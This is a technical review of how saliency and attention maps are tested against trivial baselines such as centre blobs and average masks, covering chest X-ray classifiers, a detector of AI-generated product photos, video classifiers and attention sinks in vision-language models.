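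High overlap with experts' boxes can also mislead. Qiu built a map called PACE by multiplying the classifier's map by a second one, which marks whatever looks unusual for its position in the chest. The second map comes from a different network that was never trained on disease labels. In an exploratory comparison of boxes of equal area, PACE matched the experts' boxes better than the classifier's map alone. But when Qiu covered patches of the scan and measured how the classifier's score changed, PACE was the least faithful of the three kinds of map in the study. Its overlap had improved because of information that the classifier never used.

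The objection is right, but it doesn't justify using the maps for the purpose Arun and colleagues were testing. They measured overlap because clinical researchers were already using saliency maps to show where disease is. Overlap is the right test for that purpose, and they recommend replacing the maps with a network trained to find the lesion. Finding out what the classifier used still requires an intervention, such as covering the tube.

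### Position controls in other chest X-ray studies

The 2022 benchmark did not include an average mask. It notes that some conditions, such as fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart, appear in similar places on most scans, and leaves the effect on localisation scores to future work. Radiologists are a natural upper reference, but comparing a method only with them can't show how much of its score a fixed mask would also get. *MedicalPatchNet*, which presents a self-explaining classifier, also reports pointing-game results next to those of radiologists.

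*Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) did correct for position, using measures that discount the tendency to look at the middle of the image. By one of these measures, a radiologist's gaze was only slightly more similar to the average gaze of the other radiologists than to this centre bias.

Qiu uses a different control. It converts each map into a box, then moves the box without resizing it, by shifting it, placing it at random or fixing it at the centre of the image. To pass, the original box has to beat the best of these three. Boxes from class activation mapping (a close relative of Grad-CAM) and Grad-CAM passed for two to four of seven findings on one dataset and for two of eight on another. Three radiologists passed the same test for four to seven findings, which shows that the control can be beaten.

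Class activation mapping scored 0.49 on average over eight findings. The average drops to 0.42 without the enlarged heart, which a fixed box is enough to locate.

Qiu knew of no earlier chest X-ray study that had reported a position control, but the average mask of Arun and colleagues surely serves the same purpose, although it works differently. Qiu's boxes keep their size from the model's map, so they isolate the effect of position. The average mask needs no model and reflects where each disease usually appears, so it should be harder to beat than a box in the centre when a disease is common at the side of the chest.

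### A plausible map beside a wrong diagnosis

A bright patch over the lung is weak evidence that the classifier is working, because the average mask would also put one there on every scan, often close to the lesion. A radiologist who sees such a patch on every scan may still take each one as a small confirmation.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, examined whether plausible maps accompany correct diagnoses. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on scans from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on other NIH scans and on scans from Stanford and Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the models' reported findings were false alarms, depending on the model and site.

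They measured plausibility by what they call anatomical enrichment:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the map's total score inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the chest region covers}}$$

A uniform map has $E = 1$. For the DenseNet-121, the median $E$ of the Grad-CAM maps was between 1.55 and 1.67 at each site, whether the reported finding was right or wrong. Fewer than 3% of the maps fell below 1. A doctor looking for maps that mainly highlighted areas outside the chest would have found almost none, even though about half or more of the findings were false.

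Enrichment predicted correctness no better than chance on the NIH and Stanford scans. On the Hanoi scans it was somewhat predictive, but the model's confidence was more so. Of the findings the DenseNet-121 reported on the Hanoi scans, 56.6% were wrong. The error rate was 50.3% in the half with the highest enrichment and 42.1% in the half with the highest confidence. On the NIH scans, selecting by enrichment raised the error rate slightly, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

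There is a mathematical reason not to treat such a map as a second opinion. The DenseNet-121 averages each of its final feature maps $A_k$ over the grid and passes the averages to a linear layer with weights $w_{kc}$. For this design, Grad-CAM shows the positive part of

$$M_c(u,v) = \sum_k w_{kc}A_k(u,v), \qquad \sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = HW\,(z_c - b_c)$$

Here $u$ and $v$ give the position on a grid of $H$ by $W$ cells, $z_c$ is the logit and $b_c$ the bias. The map spreads the logit over the grid, so a confident false alarm must have strong scores somewhere. Only the location of those scores could add information, and Chapagai and colleagues found that they lay in the chest for false alarms, as they did for correct findings.

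Enrichment is a crude measure because it captures only whether the map highlights the chest. A radiologist would also notice if the map marked the wrong lobe. Chapagai and colleagues did not test this with doctors, so they can't say how doctors would judge the maps.

In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023), a radiologist and two trainees judged 160 scans, first with only the model's prediction and then with a saliency map as well, and rated how useful each map was. The maps included 70 from Grad-CAM, 70 from an attention-based method, 10 drawn from expert outlines and 10 made of random noise. Readers can reject noise because it looks wrong, so an average mask would have been a harder test, since it looks reasonable on most scans but contains nothing about the patient.

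## Detecting AI-generated images: maps against a blob in the centre

Disease recurs in the same parts of the chest across patients, so an average mask does well on X-rays. Ordinary photographs have a simpler regularity because people put their subject in the middle. Kuturin and colleagues tested whether saliency maps can do better than a plain blob in the centre of the frame, in a setting where the maps might be used as evidence. Online marketplaces pay refunds based on customers' photographs, and image generators have made it nearly free to forge a photograph of a cracked cup. If a marketplace rejects a photograph as AI-generated, the customer may appeal, and a moderator who has only a probability has no visual evidence to show.

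The blob overlapped the altered part of the picture as well as the best saliency map did, but hiding the area it marked lowered the detector's output no more than hiding random areas. Occlusion, one of the best methods on this second test, had barely half the blob's overlap. With an earlier version of the detector, 96 of 100 photographs got the same empty map.

### The detector and the test images

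The dataset contains 169,751 photographs from public product reviews and 16,776 images from ten generators. Each image goes through the Perception Encoder, a large vision transformer that other researchers had trained for general use. Kuturin and colleagues left its weights unchanged, added 44 hand-designed statistics of the pixel grid, and trained only a small network on top, which outputs a positive logit for images it classifies as synthetic.

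Their first detector looked nearly perfect, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.9999 on products it had never seen. But the real photographs were WebP files and the synthetic ones were JPEGs. When they converted the synthetic test images to WebP, the score fell to 0.7254. They then retrained the detector with only the synthetic images converted, and it apparently learned to recognise the conversion, since it gave unconverted synthetic images a median probability of 0.0004 of being synthetic. They trained the final detector on images that had all gone through the same last conversion, and it scores 0.892 on files in their original formats. It still depends somewhat on compression, as a third of the images in a sample of 3,000 files saved in eight ways changed class under at least one of them.

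A saliency map would have been little help in finding this mistake. Compression leaves traces across the whole image, so even an accurate map of the first detector might have been evenly bright.

The main test used the final detector and two sets of images. The first set had 200 photographs in which an AI tool had inserted an object or repainted a region, each with a mask of the area the tool was asked to change. The second had 60 fully generated images, which had no masks because every pixel was synthetic. The detector was built for fully generated images, and it labelled only 75 of the 200 edited photographs as synthetic.

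Kuturin and colleagues made eighteen maps of each image. Fifteen came from attribution methods, six of which they had developed themselves, and three were trivial controls: random noise, the centre blob and an edge drawing. They compared the random map with the other seventeen.

### Three scores for one map

Their deletion test uses a measure called AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve. It blurs the parts of the image that a map ranks highest, then more and more of the image in the map's order, and averages the fall in the logit:

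$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[f(x) - f(x_k)\bigr]$$

Here $x_k$ is the image after the $k$th step. Kuturin and colleagues blurred 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the image, and scaled the logits by the difference between the original and the fully blurred image. They then subtracted the random map's score on the same image. A map passes if the 95% interval for its average advantage over the random map lies entirely above zero.

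Suppose the four quarters of an image contribute 3, 1, 0 and 0 to a logit of 4. Removing them in that order produces cumulative falls of 3, 4, 4 and 4, which average 3.75. A random order averages 2.5, so the correct map has an advantage of 1.25, or 0.31 after dividing by the total logit. But if each quarter contributes 1, every order averages 2.5 and no map can beat a random one. According to Kuturin and colleagues, the signs of synthesis are spread over the frame and don't form a compact object. The more evenly a detector uses these signs, the smaller the advantage a correct map can have in a deletion test.

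Pixel average precision measures a map's overlap with the mask in almost the same way as the AUPRC that Arun and colleagues used on X-rays. The map's pixels are ranked from brightest to darkest. For each pixel inside the mask, we calculate the share of pixels up to and including that one that are inside, then average those shares. If the mask has two pixels and they rank first and third, the score is the average of 1 and 2/3, or 0.83.

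The third score is the pointing game, here the share of maps whose brightest point lies inside the mask.

### What the blob gets right

These are the results for the final detector. An asterisk marks an interval that excludes zero, and the last two columns refer to the edited images:

| | Deletion advantage, edited | Deletion advantage, generated | Pixel average precision | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
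| Random control | – | – | 0.170 | 0.075 |
| Centre control | +0.037 | −0.058* | 0.462 | 0.560 |
| Edge control | +0.015 | −0.037 | 0.380 | 0.650 |
| Occlusion | +0.176* | +0.113* | 0.256 | 0.605 |
| Attention rollout | +0.159* | +0.078* | 0.360 | 0.420 |
| Region ensemble | +0.155* | +0.059* | 0.466 | 0.440 |
| Pool decomposition | +0.045* | +0.052* | 0.138 | 0.240 |
| Grad-CAM | +0.006 | −0.042* | 0.112 | 0.098 |

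The region ensemble and pool decomposition are two of their own methods. The ensemble combines three maps and fits the result to small patches that follow the outlines of objects. Pool decomposition estimates how much each part of the image contributes at the step where the encoder merges all the parts into a single summary.

Twelve of the seventeen maps beat the random map on edited images, and eight did on generated images. The blob, the edges and the three variants of Grad-CAM did not beat it on either set.

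The centre blob is level with the region ensemble on pixel average precision, and their intervals overlap almost entirely. Most of the blob's success comes from large edits. On the eight images where the edit covered more than 35% of the frame, and so could hardly avoid the middle, the blob scored 0.925 and the ensemble 0.743. On the 58 images where the edit covered between 1% and 5%, the blob scored 0.290 and the ensemble 0.336. Small forgeries are harder and more realistic, so the images that most raise the blob's pooled score are the ones where a moderator would least need a map.

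Among the maps that could be scored on all 200 images, the edge drawing scored highest in the pointing game. The strongest edge in the frame often belongs to the inserted object, whether or not the detector used it. Which map locates the edit best also depends on the measure. On a fourth measure, the share of a map's positive score that falls inside the mask, occlusion scored highest at 0.287, and the edge drawing scored 0.252.

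None of these rankings matches the deletion test. In that test, pool decomposition beat the random map on both sets of images, but it overlapped the masks less than noise did. The results differ because the mask shows where the tool changed the picture, while the deletion test measures what changes the logit. The detector didn't classify 125 of the 200 images as synthetic, so there is no reason to expect its evidence to lie in the mask.

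Kuturin and colleagues also report overlap scores that count every image the detector missed as zero. The region ensemble then drops from 0.466 to 0.200, the blob from 0.462 to 0.175 and the random map from 0.170 to 0.060. These scores are more useful for a marketplace, because an image the detector misses isn't rejected, so moderators have no rejection to justify.

### Beating noise with an untrained map

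A deletion score above random is weaker evidence than it looks. Attention rollout came third on both sets of images, but it uses only the attention weights inside the encoder, which Kuturin and colleagues had frozen. It does not use the small network they trained to separate real photographs from synthetic ones. If they had trained that network to recognise shoes instead, attention rollout would have produced the same maps.

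The same is true of two more of the twelve maps. One displays the raw attention of the encoder's last layer, and the other marks patches whose internal representation differs most from the average patch. All three maps depend on the image, but they can't show what this detector learned about forgery. They probably do better than noise because they mark places with a lot of content, where blurring changes most of what the encoder computes.

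The choice of control also makes the test easier to pass on the edited images. Kuturin and colleagues say that a map must beat the best trivial control, but for deletion they always use the random one. The blob beat the random control by an average of 0.037. Pool decomposition beat it by 0.045, only 0.008 more than the blob, and the map of unusual patches beat it by 0.051, or 0.014 more than the blob. The leading methods have much larger margins, so they would probably have passed under a stricter rule too.

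Kuturin and colleagues limit their claims to what the test supports. They call their rule necessary but not sufficient, and offer the region ensemble as a way to find an edit, not as an explanation of the verdict.

### Ninety-six photographs with the same empty map

They had first run the benchmark on the earlier detector, which was trained with only the synthetic images converted. It labelled 96 of 100 edited photographs real, and no map measurably outperformed the random one on that set. RISE returned a map for every photograph, but only the maps for the 4 not labelled real contained any positive score.

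RISE's formula explains why. The score of a location $u$ is an average of the random masks, each weighted by the model's output for the masked copy of the image:

$$S(u) = \frac{1}{Np}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot m_i)\, m_i(u)$$

There are $N$ masks, and $m_i(u)$ ranges from 0, where mask $i$ hides location $u$, to 1, where it leaves $u$ visible. The average visibility is $p$. Mask values are never negative, so if the logit is negative for every masked copy, every term in the sum is zero or negative. The map then can't contain a positive score, whatever the photograph shows.

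If the output is also nearly constant, say close to −10 however much of the image is hidden, we can take it out of the sum. What remains is −10 times the average of the masks, divided by $p$, which is about −10 everywhere. The photograph has dropped out of the formula. Two photographs split into a left and a right half, with one mask for each half, show how little is left:

| | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 |
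|---|---|---|
| Logit with only the left half visible | −9.9 | −10 |
| Logit with only the right half visible | −10 | −9.9 |
| RISE map | (−9.9, −10) | (−10, −9.9) |
| Positive part of the map | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The two RISE maps have a cosine similarity of 0.99995, and they become identical once the software drops negative values. Before that step, though, they rank the two halves in opposite order. A deletion test uses only the ranking, so a map without positive scores can pass it.

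This happened with the final detector. RISE had the highest deletion advantage on the edited images, +0.177, although only 5 of its 200 maps contained a positive score. Its overlap scores come from only those five maps, so Kuturin and colleagues don't rank them. They also note that a negative output can't be the whole explanation this time, because the detector labelled 75 of the photographs synthetic. One possible reason is that the detector labels a whole photograph synthetic but most of its masked copies real. A location gets a positive score only if the logits of the copies that show it are positive on average.

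An empty map is a reasonable answer if the map is meant to show which parts of the photograph count towards "synthetic" and the detector found no sign of synthesis. Kuturin and colleagues call it an honest answer. But it doesn't explain why the detector missed the edit, and a moderator who sees the same blank map for 96 photographs learns nothing beyond the verdict.

Every map failed on the earlier detector, but this is weak evidence against the maps because the measurements were so imprecise. The interval for occlusion ran from −0.57 to +0.23, about ten times as wide as on the final detector. Attention rollout had an average advantage of +0.24, more than the +0.159 with which it later passed, but its interval just included zero. Having half as many photographs explains only a small part of the difference in precision. When removing parts of the image hardly changes the logit, the order of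 removal makes little measurable difference, so the test can't separate good maps from bad ones. Kuturin and colleagues also conclude that the ranking of attribution methods depends on the detector as much as on the methods.

Two of thirteen methods beat the random map on fully generated images, which the earlier detector recognised more often. Across both sets, there were two successes in 26 comparisons, about what chance would produce.

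### A blank map from a fault in the code

One well-known method for transformers, which the benchmark lists as `chefer_relevance`, failed for an unrelated reason. It multiplies each layer's attention weights by the gradient of the output with respect to those weights. The software that Kuturin and colleagues used gives the user a separate copy of the attention weights, calculated alongside the ones that produce the output. Changing the copy doesn't affect the output, so no gradient reaches it in any of the 24 layers. The method therefore returned zeros at every location of all 100 photographs.

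The program didn't crash, and a blank overlay from this method looks the same as one from RISE. Kuturin and colleagues caught the failure because their benchmark rejects any map that is zero everywhere. They left the method out of the later test instead of giving it a low score, because the problem was in the software rather than the method.

Grad-CAM also returned maps that were zero everywhere for 7 of the 200 edited images and apparently for 9 of the 60 generated ones. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so those maps probably had no positive values before that step.

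Another fault exaggerated the blob's advantage over the maps. The detector processes only a square from the middle of each photograph, but the scoring program had stretched the maps over the whole frame. On the full collection of 368 edited photographs, with the earlier detector, the blob scored 0.497 on pixel average precision and the region ensemble 0.398. After the correction, they scored 0.491 and 0.489. The blob's score hardly changed because its bright spot stays in the middle either way, whereas a map that follows the picture has to line up with it to score well.

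### Blur, loose masks and missing moderators

The main test removes parts of an image only by blurring them. Occlusion also builds its maps by blurring, so the test measures almost exactly what occlusion optimises. Kuturin and colleagues acknowledge that this gives occlusion and similar methods an advantage.

On the earlier detector they also tried replacing the removed parts with the average colour. This reversed the sign for their three region methods:

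| Deletion advantage over random | Blur | Average colour |
|---|---|---|
| Single regions | −0.755 | +2.359 |
| Region ensemble | −0.835 | +1.798 |
| Smallest sufficient region | −1.055 | +0.781 |

The reversal is a good reason not to trust a ranking based on blur alone, but it doesn't show that the methods work better with the average colour. All the intervals in the second column include zero, and a few photographs dominate the averages. The first method's average advantage was +2.359, but it beat the random map on only 53 of 120 photographs. Kuturin and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison on the final detector, so we don't know whether the twelve successes would hold up under that test.

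The masks are also imprecise, because they show what the tool was asked to change, and some tools change much more. For edits by OpenAI's image generator, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside the mask, compared with 1.14% and 0.19% for the two other tools. In 37 of the 368 photographs, more of the change was outside the mask than inside. A map could lose points in these cases for correctly marking altered pixels.

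The 368 photographs show only 217 distinct scenes. When Kuturin and colleagues treated photographs of the same scene as one unit, the intervals for the overlap scores widened by 5% to 64%, but the order of the methods stayed the same. The main test didn't group the photographs this way, so its intervals are probably somewhat too narrow. The set of generated images is also small.

They didn't test the maps with moderators, so we don't know whether a map would help anyone decide an appeal or just make a rejection more convincing.

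### The centre control in earlier benchmarks and in video

A blob in the centre has been a hard baseline for attribution methods to beat for about a decade. In *Top-down Visual Saliency Guided by Captions*, Ramanishka, Das and colleagues (2016) built saliency maps for phrases in image captions, such as "a small boy", and tested them with the pointing game on a large set of photographs with boxes around the things mentioned. Their method scored 0.501, compared with 0.492 for always pointing at the middle of the picture and 0.268 for pointing at random. Pointing at the middle beat their method for people, body parts, clothing and instruments, but their method did clearly better for animals. They attributed the strength of the centre baseline to photographers' habits.

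Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, included the centre in a comparison on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs with labelled objects. Their table also reports a subset of difficult images:

| Pointing game, VGG-16 | All images | Difficult images |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 69.6% | 42.4% |
| Deconvnet | 67.5% | 44.2% |
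| Gradient | 76.3% | 56.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6% | 74.0% |

Deconvnet, which gives nearly the same map for every class, did worse than the centre on the full set. Grad-CAM did much better than the centre, so a method can beat this control. Its lead grew from 17 points on the full set to about 32 on the difficult images, where the middle of the frame is a worse guess. A benchmark with many easy photographs can therefore make good and bad methods look more alike than they are.

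The centre blob was just as competitive in a recent comparison on video. Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) present *READ*, an attribution method for VideoMamba, a classifier that processes a clip patch by patch while keeping a running summary. They tested several methods on 300 clips with boxes around the hands and objects. The centre blob hit a box in 70% of the frames, the same as integrated gradients and more than Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, which scored 66%. READ scored 81%, and MambaLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for this kind of network, scored 90%.

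The blob did much worse when Trędowicz and colleagues measured how the classifier's output changed as they removed or restored the patches each map ranked highest within a frame. On the same dataset, it scored 0.101, compared with 0.205 for integrated gradients, the weakest real method, and −0.031 for random noise. The blob beat noise here, unlike in the study of forged photographs, presumably because the classifier has to recognise what hands are doing to an object and the hands are usually near the middle. A centre blob can mark real evidence even though it doesn't depend on the image.

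Maps for different videos can also highlight the same point in time. VideoMamba goes through the clip in both directions, and its final prediction comes from the backward pass, which reaches the first frame last, so that frame's patches have faded least when the classifier makes its prediction. In 300 clips of human actions, Layer-CAM rated the first of the 16 frames most important in 86.7% of cases, MambaLRP in 67.0% and READ in 28.0%. If each frame were equally likely to be rated most important, the figure would be about 6%. Trędowicz and colleagues then fed a VideoMamba network clips of pure noise, and MambaLRP still scored the early frames highest.

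## Vision-language models: attention on the same patches whatever the word

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, tend to favour certain places in a picture, much as the video maps favoured early frames. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) mapped where LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model of this type, attended while processing single words. The maps for "knife" and "cup" shared bright patches unrelated to either object. In any one image, these patches stayed in the same places for every word of the question and the answer.

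### From patches to an attention map

LLaVA-1.5 and most similar models consist of an image encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder, usually a vision transformer, cuts the image into a grid of patches and computes a vector for each. The projector converts these vectors into the kind the language model uses for words. The language model then receives a single sequence of tokens, each representing a patch, a word or part of a word, and writes its answer one token at a time.

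In each layer, every token collects information from the tokens before it. Token $i$ has a query vector $q_i$, and each token $j$ that it can draw on has a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The attention weight from $i$ to $j$ is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. Token $i$ receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. The weights add up to 1 over the whole sequence, text included. To draw a map, software takes one word's weights for the patches and lays them out on the grid, usually after averaging over the layer's attention heads, which carry out this calculation in parallel.

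An attention weight describes only one step in one layer, so a map of these weights doesn't establish which patches influenced the word, although people read it that way. A patch with a large weight and a value near zero passes on almost nothing, and later layers may not use what it does pass on. Attention is therefore not an attribution method unless somebody shows that it tracks the output.

### How one patch hides the others

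The formula for the weights, called a softmax, explains why the maps of two words can look alike. Suppose an image has four patches, and one of them gets a high score $q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$ from every word. For simplicity, we ignore the text tokens:

| | Dominant patch | Knife | Cup | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from "knife" | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Score from "cup" | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Weight from "knife" | 0.941 | 0.047 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
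| Weight from "cup" | 0.941 | 0.006 | 0.047 | 0.006 |
| "Knife", dominant patch removed | – | 0.787 | 0.106 | 0.106 |
| "Cup", dominant patch removed | – | 0.106 | 0.787 | 0.106 |

The two maps have a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the dominant patch and 0.28 without it. In both versions, the word "knife" gives the knife 7.4 times as much weight as the cup, because removing a patch from a softmax doesn't change the ratio between the remaining weights. The maps with the dominant patch therefore already contained the difference between the words, but it was too faint to see. The z⁺ rule, by contrast, destroys the difference between two classes.

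### Why some patches attract every word

Kang and colleagues looked for the cause in the hidden states, the vectors that represent each token inside the language model. The vectors for the irrelevant patches had a few extremely large entries. In LLaVA-1.5-7B these were entries 1415 and 2533, which are also extremely large for the marker at the beginning of every text. The large entries differ between models, but each model has the same ones as the language model it was built from.

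They identify such patches by checking whether the largest of these entries is at least 20 times the root mean square of the whole vector. Vectors in LLaVA-1.5-7B have 4,096 entries, so an entry at this threshold accounts for about a tenth of the vector's squared length. The large values appear in layer 2 and persist to the end.

Researchers already knew that language models give a lot of attention to the beginning-of-text marker, full stops and line breaks, and called these tokens attention sinks. The usual explanation is that the attention weights must add up to 1 even when the earlier tokens contain nothing useful to a head, so the model puts the surplus on a token whose value vector is close to zero. Kang and colleagues concluded that some image patches play the same role and named them visual attention sinks.

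In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) traced the effect to the keys. They compared six ways of detecting sinks in ten models. The best method checked whether a patch's key points in the same direction as the main text sink's key, after subtracting the average patch key from both. It separated sinks from other patches almost perfectly in all seven models with strong sinks. Detecting sinks by the overall size of the hidden state failed in some models, although Kang and colleagues had used a slightly different measure.

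They also tested whether the direction causes the attention, in four models and on 20 images. Removing the direction from the sinks' keys reduced the sinks' share of attention within the image to zero. When they copied the text sink's key into eight random patches, those patches received 91% to 97% of that attention, compared with at most 9% when they used a random key of the same length.

### Masking, editing and redistributing

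Kang and colleagues tested whether LLaVA-1.5-7B uses these sink patches by blocking its text tokens from attending to them. Performance on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture, hardly changed, but it dropped significantly when they blocked the same number of random patches instead. The sinks also contributed less to the text tokens than other patches did, measured by the length of the value vector multiplied by the attention weight.

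They acknowledge that setting weights to zero puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, and that they chose new random patches at each layer while the sinks stayed largely the same. Resampling the patches probably makes the random control milder, since the text can still attend to a blocked patch in other layers. Information from the sink patches could also still reach the text through other patches that attend to them, or directly in the first layers, before those patches had become sinks.

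Zhang and colleagues made a gentler change. They shifted the sinks' keys along the text sink's direction to the median for the image, and left the queries and values alone. They then asked questions from V*, a benchmark about small details in large photographs, which includes a box around each object in question:

| | Most-attended patch lies on the object | Attention on the text sink | Answers that stayed the same |
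|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% → 47% | 0.57 → 0.67 | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% → 41% | 0.54 → 0.68 | 98% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0% → 72% | 0.44 → 0.65 | 94% |
| Pixtral-12B | 0% → 16% | 0.40 → 0.51 | 97% |

The answers barely changed even though the maps changed drastically. The object now ranked highest because the sinks no longer outranked it, like the knife in the four-patch example. It didn't gain attention; the freed attention went back to the text sink. In these four models, then, the raw map's brightest patches were nearly irrelevant to the answer. In each model's most affected layer, the sinks held 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the attention output.

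This doesn't hold for every model. Three of the ten had few or weak sinks. In most layers of the Gemma-4 models, tokens attend only to nearby tokens, so the question's tokens can't attend to the text sink and attend to a few patches instead. Those patches have value vectors of ordinary size, and editing their keys changed the output considerably in the largest of the three.

Kang and colleagues instead tried to use the wasted attention. They moved 60% of the weight on the sinks to the other patches, but only in heads that already attended mostly to those patches. All six models they tested improved. LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 62.0 to 63.5 on GQA, a benchmark of questions about everyday scenes, and from 50.0 to 53.7 on VizWiz, which uses photographs taken by blind people. Qwen2-VL-7B gained only 0.2 points on GQA. When they redistributed the weight in every head, LLaVA-1.5-7B could no longer produce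 answers and scored zero.

These gains don't show that the visual sinks had been distracting the model, because Kang and colleagues also took attention weight from the text sinks. Zhang and colleagues forced the freed attention onto the image and raised attention on the object by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy stayed the same. The total failure in the all-heads experiment suggests that the model needs somewhere to put surplus attention, even if it doesn't use the content of the patches that usually receive it.

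### Other images and the image encoder

The evidence for fixed positions comes from comparing different words about the same image, so it shows a partial collapse across targets. It doesn't show that the same patches draw attention in every photograph. Sinks tend to lie in the background, but the background covers different patches in different photographs. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, 90.5% of sinks were in the background of Pascal VOC photographs, compared with 82.9% of all patches. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) found that the sinks' vectors have a similarity above 0.95 across images even before they enter the language model's first layer, but patches with nearly the same vector could be anywhere in the frame.

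In a related finding, Darcet and colleagues reported in 2023 that a few patches in vision transformers develop unusually large vectors, which appear as bright specks in attention maps. According to *Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025), some vectors in DINOv2, a widely used image encoder, exceed a length of 150, while all those in its predecessor stay below 100. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) summarises the original explanation, which is that large networks reuse patches from repetitive areas, such as plain backgrounds, for internal calculations. These patches then carry little information about their own location and more about the whole image. The remedy was to train the network with registers, extra blank tokens that it can use for these calculations instead.

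Newer methods avoid training from scratch. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) identifies the neurons that create the large vectors and edits their activations to imitate registers. *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) adds registers to a copy of an existing network and trains a small part of the copy to match cleaned-up patch vectors from the original.

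Researchers disagree about whether the language model inherits its sinks from the encoder. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) measured attention over 1,000 pairs of images and questions. Each of the encoder's large-vector patches received 1.13% of the attention on average, compared with 0.15% for an ordinary patch, which the paper takes as a sign that they are important. But attention alone can't settle whether they are, because sinks that arose in the language model received even more, 1.27%, and Kang and colleagues blocked sinks with little effect.

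*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* reports instead that the language model makes little use of the encoder's large-vector patches. Zhang and colleagues provide the clearest comparison, between two models with the same image encoder but different language models. Sinks received 2% of the attention within the image in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B. If the language model is the main cause, adding registers to the encoder won't remove these sinks.

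### Does the map follow the question?

Song and Yoo (2026), in *SAGE*, compared maps of the same image across different prompts. For each layer, they took the 5% of patches with the most attention and measured how much these sets overlapped between prompts. In early and late layers, the patches were nearly the same whatever the prompt, but in middle layers they changed with it. In one photograph of a café, attention in a middle layer moved to the menu board when the prompt was about the price of an espresso and to the clock when it was about the time. Averaging over all layers can hide this change.

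The attention in some layers can also influence the answer. Song and Yoo selected a layer about three quarters of the way through LLaVA-1.5-7B, where the overlap between prompts was lowest, and steered its attention towards regions chosen by a separate vision model. This raised the score on TextVQA, a benchmark of questions about writing in photographs, from 44.0 to 54.6. Steering towards random patches gave 43.1. But the intervention was extreme, multiplying the odds of a chosen patch against any other by about 1,100, so the result doesn't show that the layer's ordinary attention map explains the answer.

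*AnswerMap* (2026) tested that more directly with Qwen3-VL-4B. It asked the model to point at an object and checked whether maps ranked that spot above a random one, where chance is 0.5. It also greyed out the top eighth of each map and counted how many correct answers changed:

| | Match with the model's pointing | Answers changed, TextVQA | Answers changed, GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, best layer | 0.380 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
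| Attention rollout | 0.457 | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| AnswerMap's own method | 0.824 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Random | 0.486 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

Attention did somewhat better than random deletion on TextVQA and no better on GQA. Rollout, which had beaten noise on the forged photographs, barely beat it here. The average position of the attention, weighted by brightness, hardly moved when the model pointed somewhere else. That position was inside the correct box for 40.0% of the objects, compared with 40.5% for always choosing the middle of the image.

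The pointing test favours AnswerMap's own method because that method is close to asking the model to point. It shows the model one strip of the image at a time and asks whether the object is in it. A few very bright patches can also keep a map's average position fixed while the rest of the map shifts with the question. The result also depends on the model, since the best attention layer of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.634 in the pointing test.

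Other measurements show that attention changes with the question. *Tinted Frames* (2026) found that questions phrased to constrain the answer reduced attention to the image as a whole and shifted attention away from the relevant region. Changing the phrasing of the question had about three times as much effect as changing the accompanying instructions.

Attention can also pass a deletion test. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) presents a model with a component for finding relevant regions. Masking the regions this component attended to most cut accuracy on V* from 83.8% to 36.5%, while masking random ones cut it only to 77.7%. Such evidence justifies reading an attention map as an attribution, but only for that component of that model.

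A sharply focused attention map does not guarantee a correct answer. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.001 between how concentrated the attention was and whether the answer was right, over 3,090 examples from three families of models. Masking the 30% of patches with the most attention still lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 points, so the models did use information in those patches.

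### Subtracting a generic map

A simple way to isolate the part of a map that depends on the question is to make a second map for a generic prompt, such as a request to describe the image, and remove what the two share. *Thinking Without Images* (2026) subtracts the generic map and keeps the positive part, while *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026) divides by the generic map.

Subtracting a generic prompt's map and dividing by it both work in the four-patch example. If the generic prompt gives the patches scores of 5, 0, 0 and 0, its weights are 0.980 for the dominant patch and 0.007 for each of the others. Subtracting these weights from the "knife" map leaves a positive value only at the knife. Dividing the "knife" map by them gives about 7.1 at the knife and 0.96 everywhere else.

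The correction also removes evidence that the two prompts share. If a photograph shows only a dog, a description of the image and an answer to "What animal is this?" may rely on the same patches. The subtracted map would then be almost empty, even though the original map marked the right patches.

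## Horse photographs with a source tag: when the repeated map is right

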